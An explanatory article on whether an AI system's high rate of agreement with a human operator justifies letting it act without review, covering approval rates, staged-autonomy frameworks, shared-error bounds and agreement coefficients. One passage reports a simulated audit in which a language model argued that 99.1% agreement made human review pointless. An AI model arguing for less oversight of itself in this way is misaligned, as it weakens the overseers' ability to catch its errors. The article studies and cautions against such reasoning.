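# High agreement with a human operator as evidence for granting an AI system autonomy

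## What agreement with an operator is, and how it is used to grant autonomy

Suppose an accounts department uses an AI system to sort supplier invoices into those to pay and those to hold for questions. On 100 invoices, the system has made the same decision as the clerk 97 times. The department's manager must now decide whether the system may pay invoices without the clerk. Companies, software developers and regulators face the same decision when they use AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments or editing records as well as producing text. Many of them decide by looking at how often the system has matched a person, and the state of Utah has written agreement thresholds into its pilots of AI prescribing. Whether a figure like 97% is enough to justify autonomy depends on how it was produced and what kind of decision it covers.

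In this example the clerk is the *operator*, the person who approves the AI system's actions or whose decisions are compared with the system's. *Autonomy* is permission for the system to act without a person approving each action first. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the system and the operator reach the same decision, here 97%. A *reference standard* is the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they measure accuracy, such as a later outcome or an expert panel's verdict. The manager doesn't have one, because nobody has checked which of the 100 invoices the company owed.

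### What counts as a match

The manager's 97 could have come about in three quite different ways, and people tend to report all of them as agreement.

If the clerk worked through the 100 invoices without seeing the system's answers, and someone compared the two lists afterwards, any match between them is *independent agreement*. Hospitals can measure it by running software in "shadow mode". In an NHS evaluation described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an AI system read chest X-rays while radiologists and other clinicians could not see its outputs, so the outputs could not influence anyone's care. *The silent trial* describes the same arrangement for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. Testing the model this way on new patients revealed that its score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50, on a scale where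 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was obstructed and the image format, and then brought the score back to between 0.85 and 0.91.

The clerk may instead have looked at each of the system's proposals and clicked "approve" 97 times. This figure is an *approval rate*, the share of the AI system's proposals that an operator accepts after seeing them. The clerk need not have formed a separate judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses an approval rate in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which promotes agents through four levels, from Intern to Principal. A Junior agent may act only after a person approves, while a Senior agent acts first and notifies people afterwards. A Junior agent becomes eligible for promotion to Senior after at least four weeks with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted.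 The framework's table of promotion gates lists this same acceptance figure as "accuracy".

The last possibility is that the system paid or held all 100 invoices itself and the clerk stepped in on three. Here the absence of an override counts as agreement. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents around language models, finds that human review commonly happens before the agent acts, after it acts, or only when a warning sign such as low confidence appears. In the second and third arrangements, the operator may have checked an unreversed action and found it sound, or may never have looked at it. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a software team revises its rules on autonomy partly because automatic updates have run for a quarter without incident. New users of the coding agent Claude Code let it approve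 everything itself in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Relaxing review in stages

Organisations that use these figures mostly propose to grant autonomy in steps. Under *staged autonomy*, a person at first reviews everything the system does, and the organisation relaxes the review as agreement accumulates. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a common way to describe the steps, defining five levels by the role left to the user.

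| Level | Role of the user | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can edit or take over its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off |
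| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "operator" only for the most hands-on of the five roles. In the wider sense defined above, an operator may fill any of them.

They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. So even with a perfect record, the manager would still have to decide how much harm a wrong payment would do.

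A person's level on the ladder also affects the evidence of agreement. People at the first two levels make many decisions themselves, which can be compared with the system's. An approver's record consists mostly of approvals and covers only the actions the agent submits. An observer's only sign of agreement is not having stopped the system. An organisation therefore has its best chance to measure independent agreement before it grants much autonomy. A record from a later stage may be weaker evidence for the next step, even when the percentage of agreement is higher.

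Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn promotion into a formula. For each skill they take a window of N consecutive outputs and compute the correction rate:

ρ = (outputs that a person had to correct) / N

The skill moves up a tier when the correction rate ρ is at or below a set threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person authorises the move. Where a validated quality score exists, a set share of the outputs must also pass it. If ρ later rises above a limit, the skill drops back automatically. Read literally, the requirement that ρ fall excludes a system that needed no corrections from the start, because its ρ is already zero. A mediocre system can meet this requirement if its reviewer loses interest and makes fewer corrections. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this second problem, writing that a low correction rate can mean competence or "a reviewer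 who has stopped checking carefully". They recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants cases to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) puts independent comparison first in its proposed stages for granting autonomy to agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. An agent would pass a benchmark, then replay past emergencies, then run in shadow mode during live events, when evaluators would measure its agreement with analysts but release none of its output. Only then would its maps enter the normal quality-control chain, where evaluators would measure how often human checkers reject them. Autonomy would come last, and only for tasks where errors are quick and easy to detect. Angelidis and colleagues found no published shadow-mode study of such an agent, and conclude that the evidence so far supports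 only assistive roles.

Businesses also get criteria from advisers. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) is an example from a market research and advisory firm, and it is an adviser's recommendation with no regulatory force. IDC would allow autonomy when six conditions hold together:

- performance stays above accuracy thresholds for the specific activity
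- the number of real transactions is large enough to be statistically significant
- no human correction during the period involved a high-severity outcome
- the audit trail is complete
- every output comes with a rationale and an indication of confidence
- the grant covers exactly the activity tested and nothing broader

IDC's signal for reducing human review of supplier risk ratings is "concurrence" of 98% or more with no high-severity overrides. In its example of a good request for autonomy, the system reports that it processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days and that the team modified 15, "a 98.8% concurrence rate". The other 1,225 count as concurrence whether or not a clerk examined them. Some of IDC's signals for other departments go beyond agreement, such as an independent bias audit in hiring. But across all departments, it calls a sustained fall in the override rate the strongest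 evidence available.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) interprets the override rate in nearly the opposite way. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rate among the indicators for auditing the *human*, and warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. Overrides fall both when the system improves and when the operator tires, so the trend alone cannot show which has happened. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests also measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit, and whether they notice materially wrong proposals in a test that blocks the action before it does harm. If approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the written policy gives it. Without such checks, IMDA's suspicion seems the safer starting point, because the operator in these arrangements has usually seen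 the proposal before deciding.

### Why organisations use agreement anyway

Agreement is easy to measure because the clerk has to deal with the invoices anyway, so a hundred comparisons accumulate quickly. Outcomes, by contrast, can take months to appear, an expert panel costs money, and many decisions have no answer key. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest assessing autonomy by running the agent alone on test tasks, adding human involvement step by step until its accuracy passes a threshold, and assigning a level according to how much help it needed. This works only on tasks where someone can already tell success from failure, and an accounts department would have to build its own set of them.

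Medical regulators have long dealt with this gap. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) in effect treats agreement as a last resort. Developers of a new test should compare it with a reference standard if one exists. If applying the standard to every patient is impractical, they should apply it to some. If there is no standard, they should consider whether experts can construct one. The FDA recommends reporting agreement with another test only if that fails, and it then replaces the term "sensitivity" (the share of people with a condition whom a test detects) with "positive percent agreement". It explains, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." It adds that a disagreement does not prove the new test wrong either, just as the clerk may be the one who got the three unmatched invoices wrong.

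Large workloads add to the pressure to reduce human review. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and a high agreement rate makes the remaining review look like wasted effort. In a simulated audit in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a language model wrote that 99.1% agreement meant human review was not meaningfully altering outcomes. The audit concerned a legal matter with 412,000 documents, so the remaining 0.9% would be about 3,700 documents.

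### What a high rate can mean

At best, the manager has 97 matches out of 100, with the clerk working without seeing the AI's answers. That figure still has three possible interpretations.

One reason the clerk and the system may agree is that both are right. For example, a supplier sends the same bill twice under different numbers. The clerk and the system each spot the duplicate and hold it, and the payment records confirm that they were right. If most matches are like this, the system has shown that it can handle invoices of this type competently.

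Another is *imitation*, reproducing what the operator would decide, whether or not it is right. Suppose the clerk always pays one long-standing supplier without checking the delivery notes, and the developers trained the system on the clerk's past decisions. The system will pay that supplier too, and would match the clerk just as well if half the deliveries had never arrived. Having the clerk work blind stops the system's answers from influencing the clerk, but it doesn't prevent imitation, because the system learned the clerk's habits during training.

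The remaining reading is *shared error*, where the system and the operator agree but are both wrong. For example, a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the bank details. The letterhead is familiar and the amount is plausible, so the clerk and the system both pay the invoice, even though neither learned from the other.

The readings can overlap, because imitating a clerk yields mostly correct payments if the clerk is careful and shared errors if the clerk is careless. All three can be present among the same 97 agreements, and the manager cannot tell their proportions from the total. Agreement bears most directly on *reliability*, which is how consistently different judges, or one judge at different times, give the same answer. The manager needs to know about *validity*, which is whether a judgement is right about the thing it is meant to measure. The choice of invoices also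 matters. A *hard case* is one on which competent people often disagree or err, and if only a handful of the 100 were hard, the agreement rate mostly reflects routine bills that almost anyone would have paid.

So far the example has assumed that each invoice has a right answer. Whether the company has already paid a bill is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the clerk's opinion. But if the company lets the clerk decide whether to pay a struggling supplier ten days early, the clerk's decision largely settles what the system should do. The company then wants the system to imitate the clerk, which would be a defect when checking whether a bill has been paid. Weber and Taneja's quality score combines imitation with factual accuracy, rewarding an output both for reading like the work of the expert's apprentice and for using source material without fabrication. One invoice can raise both kinds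 of question, and an agreement rate that records only "paid" or "held" doesn't separate agreement on one from agreement on the other.

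## What an agreement rate implies about correctness

Knowing how often the clerk is right lets the manager narrow down how many of the 97 matches can be correct. Suppose an auditor has checked a sample of the clerk's earlier decisions against delivery notes and bank records, and the manager assumes the clerk is still about as accurate. Each case has one right answer. The manager knows the agreement rate, *A*, and the operator's accuracy, *h* (the share of cases the operator gets right), and wants to find the AI system's accuracy, *m*.

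### How far apart the two accuracies can be

When the clerk and the system give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a match can never put one ahead of the other. Only a disagreement can do that, and by at most one case. Disagreements make up 1 − A of all cases, which gives

h − (1 − A) ≤ m ≤ h + (1 − A)

If a clerk processes 100 invoices and gets 90 right, and an AI system agrees with the clerk on 95 of them, the two disagree on five. The system got 85 invoices right if the clerk was right in all five disagreements, and 95 if the system was. An agreement rate of 95% is therefore consistent with the system making as few as 5 mistakes or as many as 15, compared with the clerk's 10.

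### The floor on shared errors

In the same example there are 95 matches, but the clerk was right on only 90 invoices. Even if the system matched every one of those 90, the other five matches must fall on invoices the clerk got wrong, where the system gave the same wrong answer. In general, the matches consist of cases where both are right plus shared errors, and the cases where both are right cannot exceed h. Therefore

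shared errors ≥ A − h

This is why agreement above the operator's own accuracy proves that their mistakes overlap. The overlap need not come from imitation.

Once the agreement rate A exceeds the clerk's accuracy h, each further point of agreement *lowers* the system's highest possible accuracy. If the clerk is 90% accurate, a system that agrees 95% of the time can be at most 95% accurate. At the manager's figure of 97% agreement, the maximum is 93%, and at 100% agreement the system is exactly as accurate as the clerk.

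The formulas can be checked against a numerical example in the FDA guidance. A new test and an established but imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The established test is right on 205 patients, so at least 211 − 205 = 6 of the matches must be shared errors. The example's reference standard shows seven shared errors, with both tests missing the condition in six patients and wrongly finding it in one. The new test is right on 212 patients, which is within the range of 196 to 214 given by the first formula.

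The manager could investigate only the few disagreements, which would show whether the system or the operator was right more often, but not how often either was right. In the FDA's example, two tests disagree on nine patients, and the reference standard shows that the new test was right about eight of them. The new test therefore got seven more patients right than the old one in this sample. The rechecks don't show how many patients either test got right, because the seven patients both tests got wrong are among the 211 matches, which nobody rechecked. Some test developers also use the rechecked results to correct the original table, which here would raise the apparent agreement to 99.5%. The FDA rejects this practice, pointing out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the figure.

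### Agreement when errors are independent

Now suppose there are only two options, pay or hold, and that the clerk's and the system's errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong on the invoices the clerk gets wrong than on the others. Both are right on a share hm of the cases and both wrong on a share (1 − h)(1 − m). With two options, being wrong together means giving the same answer, so

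A = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

If a clerk is 90% accurate, the agreement rate is A = 0.1 + 0.8m, where m is the system's accuracy. A system that is 80% accurate would agree with the clerk on 74% of invoices, and one that is 95% accurate would agree on 86%. A perfect system would reach only 90%, because it would disagree every time the clerk was wrong.

That last figure holds even without independence, because a system that is always right agrees with the operator exactly as often as the operator is right. A company that required 95% agreement with this clerk would therefore reject the perfect system and accept one that repeated five of the clerk's ten mistakes and made no others. The FDA similarly warns test developers that a new test better than its comparator will agree with it poorly. A worse test may also agree poorly, and the guidance states that no statistical method can distinguish the two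 cases from the agreement data. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, noted that when evaluators take the physician's diagnosis as correct, computer diagnosis looks more error-prone than it is.

A manager could also run the formula backwards to estimate the system's accuracy:

m = (A + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

If the operator's accuracy h is 90% and the operator and the system err independently, an agreement rate of 86% implies that the system's accuracy m is 95%. An agreement rate of 95% would imply that m is 106%, which is impossible, so the errors cannot have been independent. In practice, errors often overlap far more than independence predicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading language models from different companies erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

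Errors can also overlap when the two judges have nothing in common but the cases they judge. Suppose 10 of every 100 invoices should be held. The clerk and the system each pay every good invoice and, independently of each other, miss half of the bad ones, so both are 95% accurate. The formula predicts that they will both be wrong on 0.25 invoices per 100. In fact each bad invoice has a one in four chance of getting past both, so they share 2.5 errors per 100 and agree 95% of the time instead of the predicted 90.5%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) identifies this confusion in earlier work, which had treated errors that are independent for each true answer as if they were independent overall. The actual number of shared errors can be well above the floor, which is zero in the invoice example because A equals h.

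### The limits that the two error rates set

If someone knows both error rates, they can bound the shared errors directly. Write *e* for an error rate, so that the operator's is 1 − h and the system's is 1 − m. The bounds take their name from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, e(operator) + e(system) − 1) ≤ shared errors ≤ min(e(operator), e(system))

The upper bound is the error rate of the more accurate judge. The pair reaches it when the other judge gives the same wrong answer in every case the more accurate one gets wrong. The pair reaches the lower bound when their mistakes overlap as little as possible. That bound is usually zero, because two judges who are each wrong on a small share of cases can be wrong on entirely different ones. It is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, which could happen on a batch of hard cases. If the clerk is wrong on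 60% of a batch and the system on 70%, both must be wrong on at least 30%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use error rates of 10% and 5% to show how wide the range is. These are also the error rates of the 90% clerk and a 95% system. With two options, each disagreement is a mistake by exactly one of them. Adding the error rates counts every shared error twice, so the disagreement rate is

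1 − A = e(operator) + e(system) − 2 × (shared errors)

| How the mistakes overlap | Shared errors | Agreement rate | Share of the system's mistakes that a disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| As independence predicts | 0.5% | 86% | 90% |
| Every system mistake is also the clerk's | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The clerk and the system are equally accurate in all three rows. Agreement rises only because their mistakes overlap more, and it rises two points for every extra point of shared error. The last column matters if the company plans to keep the clerk as a check on the system. In the bottom row, which has the highest agreement rate, comparing the two lists would catch none of the system's mistakes.

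Evaluators often score a model against human answers and report the result as accuracy. The same identity shows when this shortcut is safe. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proved that agreement with a human is a *lower* bound on the model's accuracy if, where the human is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two options, this means that the system repeats fewer than half of the operator's mistakes. A system that agrees 95% of the time with a clerk who is 90% accurate fails this condition. It disagrees with the clerk on only five cases in a hundred, so it must repeat at least five of the clerk's ten mistakes, and its accuracy is at most 95%.

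Xu and colleagues also give an upper limit on h for when nobody has audited the operator. If two clerks decide the same invoices separately, and one being right makes the other at least as likely to be right, the share they both get right is at least the product of their accuracies. They agree at least that often, so two equally accurate clerks who agree on 81% of invoices can each be at most 90% accurate, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Xu and colleagues combined the two results by looking for models whose rate of agreement with pooled human labels exceeds this upper limit on the average person's accuracy. They concluded that several models for judging sentiment, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, were very probably more accurate than the average annotator. This assumes that the models don't repeat the mistakes in the pooled labels, which is doubtful for models that learned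 from labels of the same kind.

Without any information on accuracy, agreement puts almost no limit on shared error, because the only guaranteed upper limit is the agreement rate itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for judges who answer pairs of opposite claims. Suppose both judges accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject the opposite. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell this from two judges agreeing on the truth.

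They find a lower limit on shared errors that needs no answer key. If both judges accept a claim and its opposite, both have accepted the same false claim. In their illustration, two judges wrongly accept 10 false claims out of 100, and on six of these they also accept the true opposite, so the contradictions reveal six of the ten shared errors. In their experiments with language models, this check certified 30–78% of the shared errors after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. A manager could try something similar by asking, on separate occasions, whether an invoice should be paid and whether it should be held. The check detects few errors when judges consistently accept false claims and reject their true opposites.

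### What a limited number of cases can show

These formulas treat A as the true long-run agreement rate, but the manager has only an estimate from 100 invoices. The FDA's example gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.4% to 97.8% for 211 agreements out of 220. The same method gives an interval of 91.5% to 99% for the manager's 97 out of 100. Any sampling error in the clerk's audited accuracy adds to this uncertainty.

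Even a spotless record leaves room for doubt. If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance of seeing n matches in a row is (1 − d) multiplied by itself n times. The largest d that still gives such a run a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to d = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, crediting it to Hanley and advising its use for more than 30 cases. After 100 invoices without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3%. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes 300 invoices, and 0.1% takes 3,000. The invoices also have to be a random draw from the ones the system will handle later.

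The rule bounds the disagreement rate, not the error rate. Suppose the system matches the clerk, who is 90% accurate, on 3,000 invoices in a row. The manager can be fairly confident that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%, which puts the system's accuracy between 89.9% and 90.1%. It also means that the system repeats nearly all of the clerk's mistakes. More matches would narrow the range around the clerk's accuracy, but they cannot show that the clerk is accurate enough.

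### What more judges can recover

Statisticians have long tried to estimate accuracy without an answer key by adding judges. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why two are not enough. If judges decide whether to pay or hold invoices, each has two unknown error rates, one for holding good invoices and one for paying bad ones. The share of invoices that are bad is also unknown, so two judges leave five unknowns. Their four possible combinations of answers supply only three independent numbers, because the shares must add up to 100%. Three judges leave seven unknowns but supply seven independent numbers, which makes the problem solvable.

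A simplified case shows how this works. Assume that each judge errs equally often on good and bad invoices, that errors are independent, and that everyone does better than guessing. The formula for independent errors then becomes

2A − 1 = (2h − 1)(2m − 1)

Add a second clerk. The system agrees with the first clerk on 86% of invoices and with the second on 77%, and the clerks agree with each other on 74%. The three values of 2A − 1 are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve the system and dividing by the third cancels out both clerks:

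(2m − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

So 2m − 1 is 0.9 and the system is 95% accurate. The same steps, which don't require looking up any right answers, give 90% for the first clerk and 80% for the second.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a more general method that estimates separate error rates for each kind of mistake and allows more than two options. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a provisional guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority view. It estimates each anaesthetist's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to calculate the probability of each possible state, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Researchers now apply the method to panels of language models, as in *Can We Trust This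 Evaluation?* (2026).

Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Two of the readers agreed on 96% of the X-rays, but the model estimated that they missed about 24% and 25% of the true cases. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 and 12 percentage points. Only an estimated 5% of workers had thickening, so the readers could agree on the many clear X-rays and still miss much of the disease. Treating the majority verdict as correct would have put the two readers' miss rates lower, at about 15% and 16%.

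Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two judges, by using two groups of cases, with the condition more common in one group than in the other. Each group gives three independent numbers, so there are six numbers for six unknowns: four error rates and the condition's frequency in each group. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed.

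Both methods assume that errors are independent *given the true answer*. Among invoices that should be held, for example, one judge's mistake must not make another's more likely. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. They also assume that each judge's error rates are the same in both groups. An accounts department might group invoices by whether the supplier is new or long-standing, but a clerk who approves long-standing suppliers' invoices with little checking would violate this assumption by having different error rates in the two groups.

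Shared errors break the independence assumption and bias the results in a predictable direction. In the three-judge example, suppose the system has learned some of the first clerk's habits, so that both are 90% accurate and they agree 95% of the time. The second clerk is 80% accurate, makes independent errors and agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 97% for the system and the first clerk, and 75% for the second clerk, because it treats the shared mistakes as evidence of skill. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data in Method-of-Moments Latent Variable Estimation* (2021) derives the general result that an unmodelled link between two judges makes the third look less accurate than it is. Walter and Irwig saw that this could have happened in their X-ray data, where the third reader appeared less accurate than the two who agreed so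 often, either because that reader was worse or because the other two made the same mistakes.

A fourth judge provides more data than are needed to estimate the model's unknowns, so researchers can test whether the model fits, but Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss a violation of the model's assumptions. The FDA adds that different models can fit the same data equally well and produce very different accuracy estimates, so it recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to set an upper limit on shared error between language models judging film reviews, but the actual shared error exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

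In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) drop the independence assumption altogether. They consider a panel of language models that label items yes or no, and ask what share of the items are truly yes. If the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, the answer could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models there are. The range stays just as wide even if we assume that true yes items attract at least as many yes votes as the others. Outside evidence about the models' error rates narrows it, such as a minimum share of true yes items that a model is known to catch. In the accounts department, somebody therefore has to establish the right answer for at least some of the invoices, including some on which the clerk and the system agree.

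## What agreement statistics measure: research on annotator reliability

Developers of language software train and test models on labels that people, called annotators, assign to items such as sentences or images. Like the manager in the accounts department, these developers usually have no answer key, so they have long judged labels by how well the annotators agree with one another. A company that applies the same agreement statistics to a clerk and an AI system will run into the same problems as these developers.

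### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose the clerk and the AI system each check the same 1,000 proposed payments without seeing the other's answers. The clerk blocks 20 and the system approves all 1,000. They agree on 980 payments, or 98%, which is the same rate the system would get by approving every payment without checking it. That rate would meet the 98% agreement that IDC suggests for supplier risk ratings, as long as none of the 20 was a high-severity case.

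Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw percentages of agreement are hard to compare between tasks. The first is that tasks differ in the number of categories. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two categories and a third of the time when there are three. The second is that one category may be much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong in one of two categories and two people assign labels at random in that proportion, they agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

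*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieved:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the agreement rate and C is the agreement expected by chance. C is calculated from how often each judge gives each answer, assuming that the two choose independently. The clerk approves 98% of payments and the system approves 100%, so by chance they would both approve 0.98 × 1 = 98% of the time and both block 0.02 × 0 = 0% of the time. C is the sum of these, 0.98, which equals A, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means that the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

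### The kappa paradox

Kappa can also be low when two judges agree on almost everything, a problem that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 and that is now known as the kappa paradox. Suppose the clerk and the system each block 20 of the 1,000 payments, and 10 of these are the same. They again agree on 98%, but kappa is only 0.49. If half of all payments were bad, and each judge blocked 500 with 490 in common, agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. There are 20 disagreements in both cases, but chance agreement is 96% when blocks are rare and 50% when they are common, so the judges have much less room to do better than chance when blocks are rare.

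When chance agreement is high, small changes in observed agreement also produce large changes in kappa. If the clerk and the system had 15 blocks in common instead of 10, agreement would rise by one percentage point and kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.74. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, warn that once chance agreement is above about 0.5, small changes in its estimated value have a large effect on kappa.

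*Krippendorff's alpha* is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha with any number of judges, with missing answers, and with ordered scales on which a near miss should count as a smaller disagreement. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the judges' answers pooled together, while kappa uses each judge's answers separately. The difference is usually small. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people agree on 70 of 100 sentences, and the coefficient is 0.348 with separate estimates and 0.341 with a pooled one. Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare, because the disagreement expected by chance is then also small.

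The statistician Kilem Gwet designed *AC1* to avoid the paradox by defining chance agreement differently. With two options it is

C = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of all answers, from both judges, that fall in one of the categories. This value is never more than 0.5, and it falls towards zero as one answer becomes rare, whereas kappa's chance agreement rises towards 1.

| Payments blocked out of 1,000 | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Share of the clerk's blocks that the system matches |
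|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk 20, system 0 | 98% | 0 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Clerk 20, system 20, both 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Clerk 500, system 500, both 490 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |

AC1 is slightly higher for the system that blocks nothing than for the one that matches 98% of the clerk's blocks. That is a serious drawback when someone is deciding on autonomy, because the blocks are the reason for having a check. The last column, the share of the clerk's blocks that each system matched, is more useful to the manager than any of the coefficients. It is the same idea as the FDA's positive percent agreement, and a result of 0% is clearly bad even without a correction for chance.

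Real data can produce the same split. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On the criticisms written by human reviewers, the experts agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. The kappa alone would lead a reader to conclude that the experts hardly agreed, and the AC1 alone that they agreed well. For a yes-or-no question, the three figures are consistent with about 90% of all answers being the same. In that case, nearly all the agreement was on the common answer. When one expert gave the rarer answer, another gave it too only about a fifth of the time, compared with a tenth by chance.

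### Consistent judges who are wrong

None of these coefficients compares the labels with the correct answers. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity: if annotators label the same items differently, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. But reliability doesn't guarantee validity, and they point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. If the clerk and the system both approve every invoice with forged bank details and agree on everything else, kappa is 1.

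A single coefficient may also hide differences between easy and difficult items and between individual annotators, as Artstein shows in a later chapter on agreement studies. Artstein recommends using such studies to look for patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. For an AI system that will act alone, the manager would want a separate figure for hard cases.

### Random and systematic errors

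Whether annotators' mistakes follow a pattern can matter more than how many they make. Suppose two clerks each get 10% of invoices wrong. One makes random slips, while the other always approves long-standing suppliers without checking. A developer trains a separate AI system on each clerk's decisions, with plenty of examples and all the relevant information.

The first system can't learn to predict random slips, so it learns the rule the clerk was trying to follow. It agrees with the clerk on about 90% of invoices but is right on nearly all invoices. The second system learns its clerk's habit, so it agrees with the clerk on nearly all invoices and is right on about 90%. If the manager scores each system by its agreement with its own clerk, the less accurate system gets the higher score.

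Agreement between people is misleading in the same way. Two clerks who each make independent random errors on 10% of invoices agree on 82% of them, while two who share a mistaken habit and make no other errors agree on all of them.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured this effect by simulation so that they would know the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders at levels of agreement from a kappa of 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with their corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as developers normally do, and once against the true ones.

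When the coding errors were random, the network was more accurate than the normal test suggested, because some of its correct answers counted as mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta then simulated coders who overused the rarest label. At low kappas, the network looked more accurate than it was, because it overused the same label and its wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the coders' errors.

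Researchers in the field commonly treat a kappa of 0.8 as good and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. In the simulation, scores could be inflated in both ranges, depending on how strongly the input predicted the true label. When the relationship was very strong, scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, scores were inflated at kappas that researchers tolerate, and when it was weak, inflation could appear above 0.8. This is a bad sign for hard cases, where the available information is often a weak guide to the right answer and a clerk's habits may be the easiest thing to learn.

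Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are correlated there. If they are, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. They caution that this test will miss some patterns. The most obvious example is a habit that both coders share, because it produces no disagreements.

Another check is to give annotators the same items again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers in language technology very rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves. It treats high agreement between annotators combined with low self-agreement as a sign of systematic error or changed values. An annotator who answers out of habit would also pass this check.

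### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a model can't score higher than the rate at which people agree. On this assumption, if two clerks agree on only 82% of invoices, nobody should expect a system to score above 82%. Boguslav and Cohen found six papers that state the assumption, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that establishes it. Xu and colleagues also describe it as a heuristic that researchers assert without proof.

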